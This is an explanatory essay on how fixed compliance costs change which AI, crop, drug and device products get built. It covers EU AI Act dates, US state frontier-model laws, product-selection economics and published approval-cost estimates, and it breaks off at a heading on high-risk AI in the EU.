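# How compliance costs steer which AI applications get built

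## What compliance costs are and which rules AI developers face

Compliance costs are what a firm spends to meet a legal rule, including testing, record-keeping, outside assessors, and staff time. Much of that spending stays the same however well the product sells. Consider two applications of artificial intelligence (AI), one that helps banks estimate whether a loan applicant will repay and one that reads chest X-rays for rural clinics that have no radiologist. Suppose the law requires equally thorough testing and paperwork for both, at the same cost to each developer. The bank product will probably earn that money back many times over, but the clinic product may never do so because rural clinics are few and short of money. This can happen even though an early diagnosis can be worth far more to a patient than a clinic could pay for the software. If the developer then drops the clinic tool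 and writes software for banks, the rule has unintentionally changed which products exist.

Economists have had decades to look for this effect in genetically modified crops, drugs and medical devices, and several years in online privacy. There is much less evidence on AI because its main rules are recent and some of the most burdensome do not yet apply.

### Fixed costs, returns and diversion

A fixed compliance cost is a cost of meeting a rule that stays the same however much of the product the firm sells. A clinical study of the X-ray tool, for example, costs the same whether ten clinics buy it or ten thousand. A variable compliance cost grows with sales or use. If the law requires a bank employee to check every refusal that the loan software recommends, the cost of checking rises with the number of applicants. Delay doesn't fit neatly into either category. A developer that waits a year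 for a regulator pays salaries and interest, which are roughly fixed, but it also loses a year of sales, which is a bigger loss for a lucrative product than for a marginal one.

A fixed cost can apply to a product, a firm or a model, and this determines how much revenue is available to cover it. The clinical study applies to the product, so a developer with two diagnostic tools pays for two studies. A quality management system, the written procedures by which a company designs, tests and corrects what it sells, applies mostly to the firm, so a company with thirty products can spread the cost over all thirty. A safety evaluation of a general-purpose AI model, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject, applies to the model. Its maker evaluates each version once, and thousands of applications may run on it.

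Whether a developer can afford a fixed cost depends on the private return, which is what it expects to earn from the product after running costs but before fixed costs. Social value is the product's worth to everyone, including users' gains that the developer cannot charge for, minus the harm it does. An X-ray tool that misses tumours may have a negative social value even if it serves a deserving market, and the testing that burdens its developer may reveal the fault. A low private return therefore does not prove that a product has high social value, and a rule that removes a product does not necessarily reduce social value.

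Diversion is a shift of development from some uses to others because a rule costs more, relative to returns, for the first group than for the second. Much of the debate about regulation confuses it with a fall in total innovation. Suppose developers plan to launch 100 medical AI products next year, 20 of them for rare conditions, and then a new rule arrives. If they launch 80 instead, 16 of them for rare conditions, innovation has fallen but the mix is unchanged. If they still launch 100, but only 5 for rare conditions, the rule has diverted much of the development for rare conditions to other uses without reducing the total. A rule can also do both. Totals for patents, start-ups or venture funding can help show whether innovation has fallen, but they are nearly useless for detecting diversion, which requires data on what each product is for.

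Lawmakers sometimes want rules to steer developers away from certain applications. Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has banned AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and the ban would be succeeding if developers of such systems turned to other work. The worry is that rules may also unintentionally steer developers away from products that have high social value but earn their developers little.

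### How the United States approves crops, drugs and devices

Most of the older evidence comes from American premarket review, a regulator's check that a product must pass before anyone may sell it. Review procedures differ in what they require and what counts as a separate product.

Up to three federal agencies review a genetically modified crop, under a division of labour that the White House set out in 1986. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service, part of the Department of Agriculture, considers whether the plant could become a pest to other plants or spread one. It also oversees field trials, and a developer that wants to sell seed without further supervision submits the trial data with a petition for "nonregulated status". (The service introduced wider exemptions in 2020, but a federal court struck them down in December 2024, restoring the older procedure.) If the plant makes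 its own pesticide, as insect-resistant maize does, the Environmental Protection Agency must register the pesticidal substance and either limit how much of it food may contain or exempt it from a limit. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consults with the developer on whether food from the crop is as safe as its conventional counterpart. The law doesn't require this consultation, but developers of commercial crops have almost always gone through it. Approval has traditionally covered a single "event", meaning one insertion of DNA into one plant line, so a company that puts the same gene into maize and cassava goes through the process twice.

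A drug developer starts with laboratory and animal tests and sends the results to the FDA before testing the drug in people. Human trials usually run in three phases. Phase 1 looks for a safe dose in dozens of volunteers, Phase 2 looks for signs of benefit in up to a few hundred patients, and Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to several thousand. The developer then files an application, and the FDA reviews the trial data, labelling and manufacturing. To approve the drug, the FDA must find evidence that it is safe and substantial evidence that it works. Approval covers a stated use, and marketing the drug for another disease generally requires new trials. Orphan drugs, which American law generally defines as drugs for diseases with fewer than 200,000 patients in the country, go through the same stages, but their developers have far fewer patients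 from whom to recover the cost.

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes, and the compliance burden depends on the class. Class I covers low-risk devices such as elastic bandages. Their makers register with the FDA and follow general rules on labelling and manufacture, and most of these devices need no review before sale. Class II covers moderate-risk devices such as infusion pumps and powered wheelchairs. Their makers usually submit a notification, called a 510(k), showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. This often takes laboratory testing but no clinical trial. Class III covers devices that sustain life or carry a high risk, such as pacemakers and replacement heart valves. These normally need premarket approval, for which the maker must show safety and effectiveness directly, usually with clinical data. A new kind of device with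 nothing to compare it to falls into Class III by default, unless its maker persuades the FDA that the risk is low enough for a lower class. The FDA can also reclassify a whole type of device into a class with lighter requirements. Most AI diagnostic software on the American market was cleared as Class II.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, mainly regulates uses, so the rules an application must meet depend on its purpose, such as hiring or diagnosis. It entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the most important dates. The table follows the amended text and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

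| Class | Examples | Consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Non-consensual sexual deepfakes | No sale or use | 2 February 2025; deepfake ban 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk, listed uses (Annex III) | Hiring, credit scoring, education, law enforcement | Testing, documentation and oversight duties | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk, regulated products (Annex I) | Safety components of medical devices, toys, lifts | The same, alongside product law | 2 August 2028 |
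| Transparency duties | Chatbots, synthetic images | Disclosure and labelling | 2 August 2026, with a transition to 2 December 2026 for marking by existing generators |
| Everything else | Spam filters | No duties specific to the product | – |

High-risk AI systems face the strictest rules short of a ban. Their providers must manage risks, govern the training data, keep records, build in human oversight, achieve adequate accuracy and cybersecurity, run a quality management system, and put the system through a conformity assessment (a formal check that it meets the requirements). Apart from the quality management system, nearly all of these duties apply to each product separately.

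Both applications from the opening example can be high-risk. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from the leasing industry's European federation, confirms that software for judging people's creditworthiness is high-risk, so the rules apply to the bank product from December 2027. The X-ray tool follows the product route and the August 2028 date, provided that device law already requires an outside body to assess it. The AI Act's added cost for this tool is still uncertain because the Commission may now disapply requirements that overlap with a product law, such as the one on medical devices, where that law gives equal protection, as DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. Machinery has already left the direct high-risk regime and will get its AI requirements through machinery law.

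The Union postponed the dates because the technical standards were late. A developer that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply. Without one, it has to decide for itself what "adequate" testing means, and an assessor may disagree. In the preamble to the 2026 regulation, the legislators conceded that the delays had produced "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". The law firm Cooley puts the deferral at 16 months for the listed uses and 12 months for AI inside regulated products.

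Classification depends on a system's intended purpose, so developers have some control over whether their system counts as high-risk. Under the amended definition, a component that only assists users or improves efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger people or property. DLA Piper contrasts software that optimises a factory's energy use, which may fall outside the high-risk class, with software that detects overheating and shuts the plant down, which will fall within it. A developer could therefore avoid the high-risk duties by selling the optimiser without the safety feature, in which case the rules would have changed what the product does.

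A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An established credit-scoring product may therefore run for years without the compliance costs that a new rival faces. The Act also gives smaller firms some relief. Each member state should have a regulatory sandbox running by 2 August 2027, where firms can test a product under a regulator's supervision, with guidance or temporary relief from rules.

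Besides its risk classes, the Act places duties on makers of general-purpose models, which a developer meets once for each model, whatever applications others build on it. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. Makers of the largest models, which the Act initially identifies by training computation above 10^25 operations, have further testing and reporting duties. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model must still meet the high-risk duties for that tool. The suppliers of its AI components, including the model's maker, must agree in writing to give the company the information and technical access it needs to comply.

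### State laws on frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois regulate only the developers of the largest models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three statutes as sharing one template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the European threshold. A large frontier developer is a company that trains such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

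California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). It addresses catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage (*Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025, Emerging Technology Observatory copy). Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing such risks. Companies that train a frontier model but fall below the revenue threshold for large developers have fewer duties, but they must still publish a transparency report on each model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The basic version of this report covers matters such as the model's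 release date, intended uses and any restrictions on use.

New York's version, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's text of the Act requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework, send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models, file a disclosure statement every two years and pay a share of the scheme's running costs. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. The Act exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state.

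The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* phases in its duties. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. From 1 January 2028, it must also publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit by an independent third party with no financial interest in the developer. Neither of the other states requires such an audit.

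These laws impose costs per firm (the framework, the audit, the disclosure statement) or per model (the transparency report). The costs don't depend on whether a customer uses the model for lending or for reading X-rays. The supplier of the clinic tool would have no obligations under these laws unless it trained a frontier model itself. New York's definition counts only the computing power that a developer has used or intends to use, so adapting another company's model should not bring a small supplier under the law.

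Each additional state also adds less than the full cost of compliance for the developers it covers. In New York and Illinois, a developer can meet the transparency requirement with a model card or system card, the technical description that large AI companies already tend to publish at release. Illinois will also accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own if its emergency management agency finds the federal one at least as strict on incident reporting and audits.

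## Why a fixed cost removes some products and not others

Let R be the private return a developer expects from a product, F the cost of developing it and C the fixed cost of complying with a rule. Without the rule, the developer builds the product if R is at least F. With the rule, R must be at least F + C. The rule therefore removes products with an expected return between F and F + C. Products expected to return less than F would not have been built anyway, and those expected to return more than F + C are still built, but at a smaller profit.

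Social value is not part of this condition. Some developers care about it, and charities and universities build software that will never pay for itself, but a company that can't cover its costs will eventually run out of money. If two products have the same return, the same fixed cost will remove both or neither, even if one is worth ten times as much to its users.

A developer that sets its own price has presumably already chosen the one that earns the most, and a fixed cost doesn't change which price that is, so charging more wouldn't help recover the cost. If the X-ray tool earns most at $5,000 a year per clinic because too many clinics would refuse to pay $6,000, they will still refuse after the developer has paid for a clinical study. A variable cost, such as an extra dollar per scan, does raise the most profitable price, so the clinics bear part of it. With a fixed cost, the return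 rises only if competitors leave the market and their customers switch, which doesn't help a product that had no competitors.

### A worked example

Five applications, A to E, each cost $1 million to develop (F = 1, in millions of dollars). A new rule requires a check that costs $400,000 per application (C = 0.4). The table gives each application's private return and social value, after subtracting running costs but not fixed costs.

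| Application | Private return | Social value | Profit without the rule | Profit with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 | 12 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| B | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| C | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| D | 5 | 7 | 4 | 3.6 |
| E | 20 | 22 | 19 | 18.6 |

Without the rule, all five applications get built. The rule raises the return an application must earn from 1 to 1.4, which eliminates A and B. Society loses their combined value of 13.5 but saves the 2 needed to develop them, for a net loss of 11.5, of which A accounts for 11. The three survivors also spend 1.2 on compliance, bringing the total cost of the rule to 12.7 before counting any benefit from the checks. A and B would have provided more than a quarter of the industry's social value but only about a twelfth of its returns, so losing them would barely change its revenue figures.

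Uncertainty about approval raises the required return further. If the regulator approves only two products in three, and developers must spend 1.4 before they learn the decision, a product needs a return of 2.1 when approved to break even on average. Application C, with a return of 2, would then not be built either.

The proportional rise in the bar also depends on how F compares with C. As AI tools make software cheaper to write, F falls, while the price of a clinical study or an outside assessment may not. At a development cost of 0.2, the same check would triple the bar, from 0.2 to 0.6, instead of raising it by 40%. The band of affected returns stays the same width, but it probably contains many more products, because small software projects are far more common than large ones.

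The example so far shows only how a fixed cost removes products, but it can also divert developers from one product to another. Suppose a team can take on only one project. If every project on its list needs a check that costs the same, all the profits fall equally and their order stays the same, so the team makes the same choice as before unless its favourite now loses money. The order can change when some projects are exempt. Application D earns a profit of 4 without the rule and 3.6 with it. If the team could instead build an exempt product with a return of 4.8 and a profit of 3.8, it would choose D without the rule and the exempt product with it. The team would drop D even though D is far from the band between 1 and 1.4 and would still have made good money. A rule on a use can therefore divert developers even from profitable products, if they have an unregulated alternative that pays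 nearly as well.

### Why a valuable product may earn little

Application A is worth 12 but earns its developer 1.1, while E is worth 22 and earns 20. In *Product Selection, Fixed Costs, and Monopolistic Competition* (1976), the economist Michael Spence argued that fixed costs select against products whose revenue captures only a small part of their surplus. A product's surplus is the total amount buyers are willing to pay for it minus the cost of supplying it.

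A product can be worth more to customers than its developer earns from it, because a seller usually charges everyone about the same price. Take two diagnostic tools with no running costs, each with four possible customers. Every customer for the first tool would pay up to $300,000, so the developer charges that and earns $1.2 million, which is all the tool is worth to them. The customers for the second would pay up to $1.2 million, $600,000, $400,000 and $300,000. Whichever of those four prices the developer picks, it again earns $1.2 million, but the tool is worth $2.5 million to its customers. If a developer must earn $1.4 million to cover its fixed costs, neither tool gets built, though society would gain from the second.

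Economists describe the difference with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity is constant at ε and the seller has no rivals, its return is (ε − 1)/(2ε − 1) of the product's surplus. That comes to 44% when the elasticity is 5, a third when it is 2 and a sixth when it is 1.25. The less willing buyers are to walk away, the smaller the share of the surplus that ends up with the seller. (The seller does charge them a higher price, but the keenest buyers would have paid far more still.)

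Dixit and Stiglitz (1977), in *Monopolistic Competition and Optimum Product Diversity*, say a product should exist if its revenue plus the consumers' surplus (the most customers would pay minus what they do pay) covers its costs. A developer counts only the revenue, so it may not build a product that passes this test. This wouldn't happen if the seller could charge each customer the most that customer would pay, because the revenue would then include the surplus. Companies that sell software to large organisations negotiate prices with each customer, so the problem is probably milder for them than for makers of consumer apps.

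In the test, the cost of a worthwhile check counts as a real cost. Application A passes easily, at 12 against 1.4. B passes by only 0.1, so if the check is necessary, very little is lost when B disappears.

Dixit and Stiglitz found that when products differ in demand or cost, the market can supply the wrong ones. It is biased against goods that a few people want intensely, and their example is opera losing out to football. It is also biased against products with high fixed costs and low running costs, which would sell in large quantities and leave buyers with a large surplus if anyone made them. Software already has this cost structure, and a fixed compliance cost makes it more extreme.

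Their model doesn't always imply a bias. When all the products in an industry are alike in cost and demand and the elasticity is constant, the market supplies exactly the best number of products achievable without subsidies. With other kinds of demand, it can supply too many or too few. Two of the model's simplifications matter for the rural clinic. It excludes effects on third parties, such as the people a patient with undiagnosed tuberculosis would infect. It also measures benefits by willingness to pay, which for a poor clinic depends more on its budget than on its patients' needs.

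Effects on third parties can distort the mix of products even where no rule applies. In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu (2023) combined results from several studies with rough estimates of these effects and of firms' mark-ups. He concluded that markets may substantially misdirect innovation in industrial automation, health care and energy. The mix of products before a rule is therefore not an ideal baseline for measuring the rule's damage, and the rule could happen to improve it.

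### When there are too many products

The calculation for A and B assumed that when a product disappears, all its value is lost. Often another product would have served most of the same customers. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, showed that too many firms tend to enter a market for identical products if each has to pay a fixed cost to start. They attribute this to business stealing: a new firm earns income from every sale, but some of its customers were already buying the same thing from a rival, and society gains little when they switch.

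In their model, the benefit to society of one more firm is its profit minus the value lost when existing firms cut their output. That loss is the size of the cut multiplied by the gap between the price and the cost of making one more unit. If the price is above that cost and existing firms cut back, the last firms to enter make money while making society worse off. With a straight-line demand curve and firms that compete by choosing how much to produce, seven firms enter where three would be best, and 26 where eight would be best. The waste is small compared with the excess entry, at about 7.8% of the surplus the market could generate before fixed costs in the first case and 3.8% in the second.

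The developer of application B could be such a firm. If 0.8 of B's social value of 1.5 only replaces what its customers already got from a similar product, B adds 0.7 to society but costs 1 to develop, so society is better off without it.

Mankiw and Whinston point out that a licensing fee would improve welfare in their example. A compliance cost would not, unless the check is useful in itself, because a government can spend the fee on something else, whereas testing and paperwork use up people's time. In this model, free entry drives profits to zero, so consumers receive the entire surplus. A higher fixed cost leaves fewer firms and less output, so consumers lose and no revenue offsets their loss.

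Product variety has the opposite effect to business stealing, because a firm that enters with a different product collects only part of what the new option is worth to buyers. In the version of the model that Spence used, this effect always outweighs business stealing, so too few firms enter, but other economists have found plausible cases in which too many do. Mankiw and Whinston concluded that when products differ, it is generally unclear whether too many or too few firms will enter.

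Even with identical products, the market can end up with too few firms, though never by more than one. This shortfall matters most when the best number of firms is one, because the market then has none. With straight-line demand, a sole seller's return is two-thirds of the surplus it creates. A tool that would return 1.1 but cost 1.4 to develop and check therefore won't be built, even though it would create a surplus of 1.65. A simple count of lost products doesn't distinguish between a fixed cost that removes the twentieth hiring tool, which may do no harm, and one that removes the only tool for a rare disease, which leaves patients with nothing.

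### When approval makes buyers willing to pay more

A check may also raise the return R, which has so far been the same with and without the rule, because buyers who cannot judge a product themselves may pay more once someone else has judged it. The argument goes back to Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), whose main example was used cars. Suppose half the X-ray tools on sale are good and worth $10,000 a year to a clinic, and the other half are bad and worth $2,000. A clinic that can't tell them apart will pay at most $6,000. If the makers of the good tools need $7,000 to cover their costs, they leave, and only the bad tools remain. A check that keeps the bad tools out would let the good ones sell for up to $10,000.

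In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Michael Metzger confirmed that hidden quality generally produces this kind of market, but found that a minimum quality standard may or may not make society better off.

Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009), in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, modelled how approval could increase demand even if it hardly improves safety. In their model, no one knows a product's quality for certain, but the firm has a better estimate than the regulator. The firm can run up to two costly experiments, whose results are public, before it submits the product or withdraws it. The regulator wants higher quality than the firm does and can reject the product. Because the firm has to meet this higher standard, it runs more experiments than it would if it decided alone, and buyers face less uncertainty about the products that are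 approved. In the second half of the model, users try products one at a time and switch when they are disappointed. They use more of the regulated products and switch more readily to better ones, even though they have no particular dislike of risk. But the model leaves out some of the costs of approval, so it doesn't show whether the extra demand would cover the full cost.

For application A, it would have to raise the return by 27%, from 1.1 to 1.4. B would need 8%.

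The best evidence that testing raises demand comes from coronary stents, the small tubes that hold open a blocked heart artery. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, studied hospital purchases in the United States and the European Union from 2004 to 2013. European certifiers checked only that a stent was safe, while the FDA also required proof that it worked, which usually meant a large randomised trial. Many stents were therefore on sale in Europe during their American trials. As those trials progressed, European use of these stents became steadier and rose on average. Use of stents that were not in American trials showed neither change. Uncertainty about quality was similar in the two groups at the start, which makes it more likely that the trials caused the difference.

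By their estimates, the European market would shrink significantly without any testing, and Europe would do best with trials at least 16 months longer than it required. The American requirements were statistically indistinguishable from the best possible policy.

The same study also illustrates the entry condition. American doctors had an average of 11 stents to choose from, while European doctors had 39. Of the stents sold in Europe, 81% never reached the United States, but these made up only 23% of the stents that European doctors used. Grennan and Town found that manufacturers chose which stents to put through American trials based on the profit they expected there. The missing stents were mostly minor products in a market worth almost $8 billion a year worldwide, and doctors had close substitutes for them. The study therefore doesn't show that longer trials would also be worthwhile for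 a device with a few hundred patients and no substitute. The FDA's reclassifications of whole device types provide a more direct test, because each removed part of the cost for manufacturers on a known date.

The evidence on demand for medical AI consists mostly of surveys. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 American adults to imagine that an AI model was diagnosing their rash and to choose one visit from each of several pairs. FDA approval raised the chance that they would choose a visit by 11 percentage points. The presence of a clinician raised it by 18 points, and AI that outperformed specialists raised it by 32 points compared with AI that did worse than a general practitioner. Another survey experiment, *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*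 (2026), found that learning of an AI device's regulatory approval raised the odds that a patient intended to use it by 73%. Neither result directly implies a higher R. Bracic and colleagues told respondents that all the visits cost the same, and in practice the buyer is usually a hospital.

Certification by the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, had the same effect in that survey as FDA approval. This weakens the argument for making a check compulsory in order to raise demand. If a respected private body offers a certificate, a developer whose sales would rise by more than the cost will buy one voluntarily. A law then changes the behaviour only of developers whose extra sales would not cover the cost. The argument for a compulsory check is stronger where buyers trust no private certifier, or where one bad product would put them off the whole category.

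Better information may also move buyers between products without bringing in new ones. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, gave participants a pool of ten AI systems, some of them bad, and let them hand each decision to a system or make it themselves. When participants could see each system's accuracy, they avoided many of the bad ones but did not use AI more often. Even with full information, they handed over only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. A good product can take buyers from bad ones this way, but approval may not enlarge a tiny market as its developer hopes.

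Results for trust labels on AI products are mixed too. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one study in which labels raised users' trust and another that found no increase, possibly because labels matter most for systems people already find moderately trustworthy. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification, acknowledges that many buyers choose based on price, convenience, speed or brand.

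### When the cost grows with sales or several products share it

A charge proportional to returns is much easier on small products than a flat one. To cover the 2.0 that five checks cost, the charge would have to be 6.8% of the five applications' combined return of 29.4. A would pay 0.075 and still make a small profit, but a charge above about 9% of returns would make A unprofitable.

A levy on profits avoids even that. Suppose the government pays for all five checks and recovers the 2.0 from the developers' net profits, which total 24.4 before the rule. The rate is then about 8.2%, so E pays about $1.56 million and A about $8,000. All five products survive, because a levy that takes only a share of the profit cannot turn it into a loss. Society keeps the 13.5 of value from A and B and spends 2.8 on developing and checking them, so it is 10.7 better off than when each developer pays for its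 own check. Real companies can hide or shift profits, so an actual levy would not match these figures exactly.

Compliance costs can also vary with risk, as they do across the FDA's device classes. Many harmless products with small returns then avoid most of the cost. This works only as well as the regulator's guess about the risk, which it has to make before anyone has studied that risk.

A check that serves several products has a similar effect. If four applications share a check that costs 0.4, each one's share is 0.1, which lowers the threshold to 1.1, and A just clears it. A company can share a check across its own products, as with a quality management system, or with other companies, as with the evaluation of a general-purpose model. Sharing within a company favours large developers. A start-up whose only product is A bears the full 0.4, so A might be viable at a large firm but not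 at a small one.

### When the missing products are harmful

Application A appeared to be the largest loss in the example because its social value was 12. Now suppose the check would reveal 13 of uncounted harm, such as tumours that the software misses. A's true social value is then −1, and developing it costs another 1, so society gains 2 when it disappears. After subtracting the 0.5 lost with B and the 1.2 that the surviving applications spend on checks, the rule leaves society 0.3 better off instead of 12.7 worse off.

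That outcome is partly luck. A's developer gave up because of the price of the check, which no one ever ran, and would have given up on a harmless version too. With the levy, someone would run the check on A at a cost of 0.4, and the regulator could refuse A because it was dangerous. A would be missing from the market in both cases, so its absence alone doesn't show whether patients lost a useful tool or escaped a bad one.

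Products with low returns may be harmful because a developer that expects to earn little may skimp on testing, and one with few assets has less to lose in a lawsuit. But some harmful products are very profitable, including those that make money by keeping people hooked or by selling their personal data, and a fixed cost does little to deter them. Low profit isn't a sign of high social value either, since B earns little mainly because it is worth little.

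The effect of a rule therefore depends on the products with returns between F and F + C, which may be unlike unprofitable products in general. Even a modest compliance cost does a lot of damage if these products resemble A as it first appeared, but very little if they resemble B. The larger C is, the more this range includes products that would have made a comfortable profit.

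## What approval costs, and how far the figures can be trusted

How many products a rule removes depends largely on C, the fixed cost of complying with it. Published estimates run from about $50,000, for approving a genetically modified crop in one country, to $75 million for a high-risk medical device in the United States. The estimates vary partly because the products differ and partly because some include only fees and safety tests, while others include nearly everything a company spent before its first sale.

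The cost that matters for diversion is the extra amount a developer spends on one product because the rule exists. Few people can measure it. Regulators see the finished application but not the bills, which companies tend to keep secret. Researchers have therefore relied on surveys of companies, interviews with specialists, and lists of tasks priced at an hourly wage.

### Genetically modified crops

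The best-known figure is $136 million for a new trait, a property such as insect resistance that an inserted gene gives a plant. It comes from a 2011 survey that CropLife International, the industry's global federation, commissioned from the consultancy Phillips McDougall. BASF, Bayer, Dow, DuPont, Monsanto and Syngenta took part. According to Ontario Grain Farmer's *Putting a price on plant biotechnology*, the survey covered traits in canola, maize, cotton and soybeans introduced between 2008 and 2012. Each had approval for cultivation in two countries and for import in at least five.

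Only $35.1 million of the total, or 26%, was regulatory: $17.9 million for safety studies and $17.2 million for registration. The rest paid for finding genes, testing them in plants and breeding them into commercial varieties, most of which a company would have to do under any rules. Phillips and Williams (2023), in *A Meta-Analysis of GM Crops Regulatory Approval Costs*, suspect that regulation also drove up some of this spending. Before 2002, companies evaluated about 300 candidates per trait in late discovery. By 2008–2012 they evaluated about 4,000, perhaps because they wanted to weed out anything regulators might question. Cheaper laboratory screening could equally explain the increase.

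By 2022, the industry's average cost had fallen to $115 million, while the time from discovery to sale had risen from 13.1 to 16.5 years. Bayer's *Regulatory Process of GM Crops*, which gives the newer figures, puts the regulatory phase at five to seven years but doesn't say how much of the cost is regulatory.

Kalaitzandonakes, Alston and Bradford (2007), three university economists and scientists, estimated compliance costs by pricing the individual tests, using interviews with the people who prepare applications and typical dossiers for maize traits. Their estimates for insect-resistant maize ran from $6.6 million to $14.8 million. ISAAA's *Compliance Costs for Regulatory Approval of New Biotech Crops* (2007), a summary from a non-profit that promotes crop biotechnology, attributes part of that range to developers' differing guesses about which trials regulators will want. Four kinds of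 work made up 60% of the variable costs: growing tissue samples, analysing the plant's composition, producing and studying the new protein, and describing the inserted DNA. The estimates leave out safety work before the application, profits lost to delay, and the cost of keeping the crop out of countries that haven't approved it.

Phillips and Williams later pooled 49 estimates of approval costs for maize, cotton and soybeans. The average was $7.8 million for one trait in one market, and the estimates ranged from $53,000 to $14.8 million. Estimates made after the approval process had begun or finished were about eight times as high as forecasts, a gap Phillips and Williams attribute to forecasters' optimism.

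This average is much less reliable than it looks, because 36 of the 49 figures are the low and high ends of ranges from the 2007 study. Those 36 average about $10.3 million, and the other 13 about $0.9 million. All 36 are after-the-fact figures. Without them, the six remaining after-the-fact estimates average roughly $0.7 million and the seven forecasts $1.1 million, so the evidence that forecasts are too optimistic disappears. Phillips and Williams warn that estimates from the same team may share assumptions.

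The 36 figures also barely differ between countries. The low estimate for insect-resistant maize is between $6.6 million and $6.9 million in all nine markets, from the United States to the Philippines. A developer probably pays for most of the tests once and sends the results to every regulator. Phillips and Williams multiply their average by seven markets to get $55 million, which they consider broadly consistent with the industry's $35.1 million. If the tests are shared, this total counts many of them seven times. Sharing also lets the developer of a trait for a worldwide crop spread the cost of tests over many markets, while the developer of a trait for a local crop must recover it from one.

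A potato that resists late blight is at the other extreme. ISAAA's *Cost of Developing a GM Crop Demystified* (2016) describes a study of two non-profit projects. The study estimated that releasing one such variety in a developing country costs $1.3–1.5 million over eight or nine years. This covers the whole project, so the comparable industry figure is $136 million.

Much of the gap has little to do with regulation. Potatoes grow from tubers, so scientists can insert genes directly into a variety that farmers already plant. The six companies spent $28 million per trait breeding it into commercial varieties and testing those over wide areas. They spent another $59 million discovering genes and refining the DNA they would insert. A project that starts from known resistance genes can avoid most of that second expense. The potato also needs approval in only one country, and its developers plan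 to give it away.

Even so, the industry's regulatory spending comes to $5 million for each of the seven markets, more than three times the potato's entire budget. Lower salaries and a smaller file of evidence probably explain much of the remaining difference. The 13 estimates from outside the 2007 study, all for developing countries, are of the same order of magnitude as the potato's budget. Some low figures may leave out costs that taxpayers bear, since China and India subsidise approvals for public institutes and local companies. The potato's budget is therefore a better guide than the industry survey to whether a public institute can afford to release a local crop. According to ISAAA, the expected expense has deterred publicly funded institutions from developing biotech crops.

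None of these estimates includes the cost of delay, which can be far larger. Approval of insect-resistant cotton in India cost about $2 million, while a two-year pause in the process cost farmers more than $100 million. Phillips and Williams also describe a study of four crops in the Philippines, in which quadrupling the direct cost of compliance reduced the crops' net benefits by 1% to 7%, while a one-year delay reduced them by 12% for insect-resistant rice and 36% for a virus-resistant tomato. Most of these losses fall on farmers and consumers, so the developer's accounts would show only a small part.

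### Medical devices

The standard source for devices is a survey by Makower, Meer and Denend (2010), *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation*, which covered 204 companies, most of them young. Bringing a device to market through the lighter 510(k) route cost $31 million on average, of which $24 million went on activities dependent on or related to the FDA. Premarket approval, the stricter route, cost $94 million, of which $75 million went on such activities. Trade associations for device makers and venture capitalists supported the work.

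The regulatory share is more than three-quarters on both routes, against 26% for crops. Much of the difference probably comes from how regulatory costs are defined. The crop survey separated out two regulatory stages, whereas "related to the FDA" can include a clinical trial and all the work around it. A young company with one product may do little for years but prepare for clearance and wait for it, so much of its rent and payroll could count as regulatory.

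The $24 million figure is also a poor guide to the cost of the 510(k) route as a whole. Many devices on that route need no clinical trial, and established manufacturers use it for new versions of products they already sell. Start-ups are more likely to bring something unfamiliar, for which the FDA may want more evidence. They may be the right companies to ask about inventions that never get built, but multiplying their average cost by the number of devices cleared each year would greatly overstate the total.

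The $51 million gap between the two routes does not measure what a manufacturer would save if the FDA moved its device to a lighter class, because careful companies would test high-risk devices more heavily than others under any rules. Neither figure includes the sales lost during review, a cost that is heaviest for the first company to bring a new kind of device to the regulator.

### High-risk AI in the European Union

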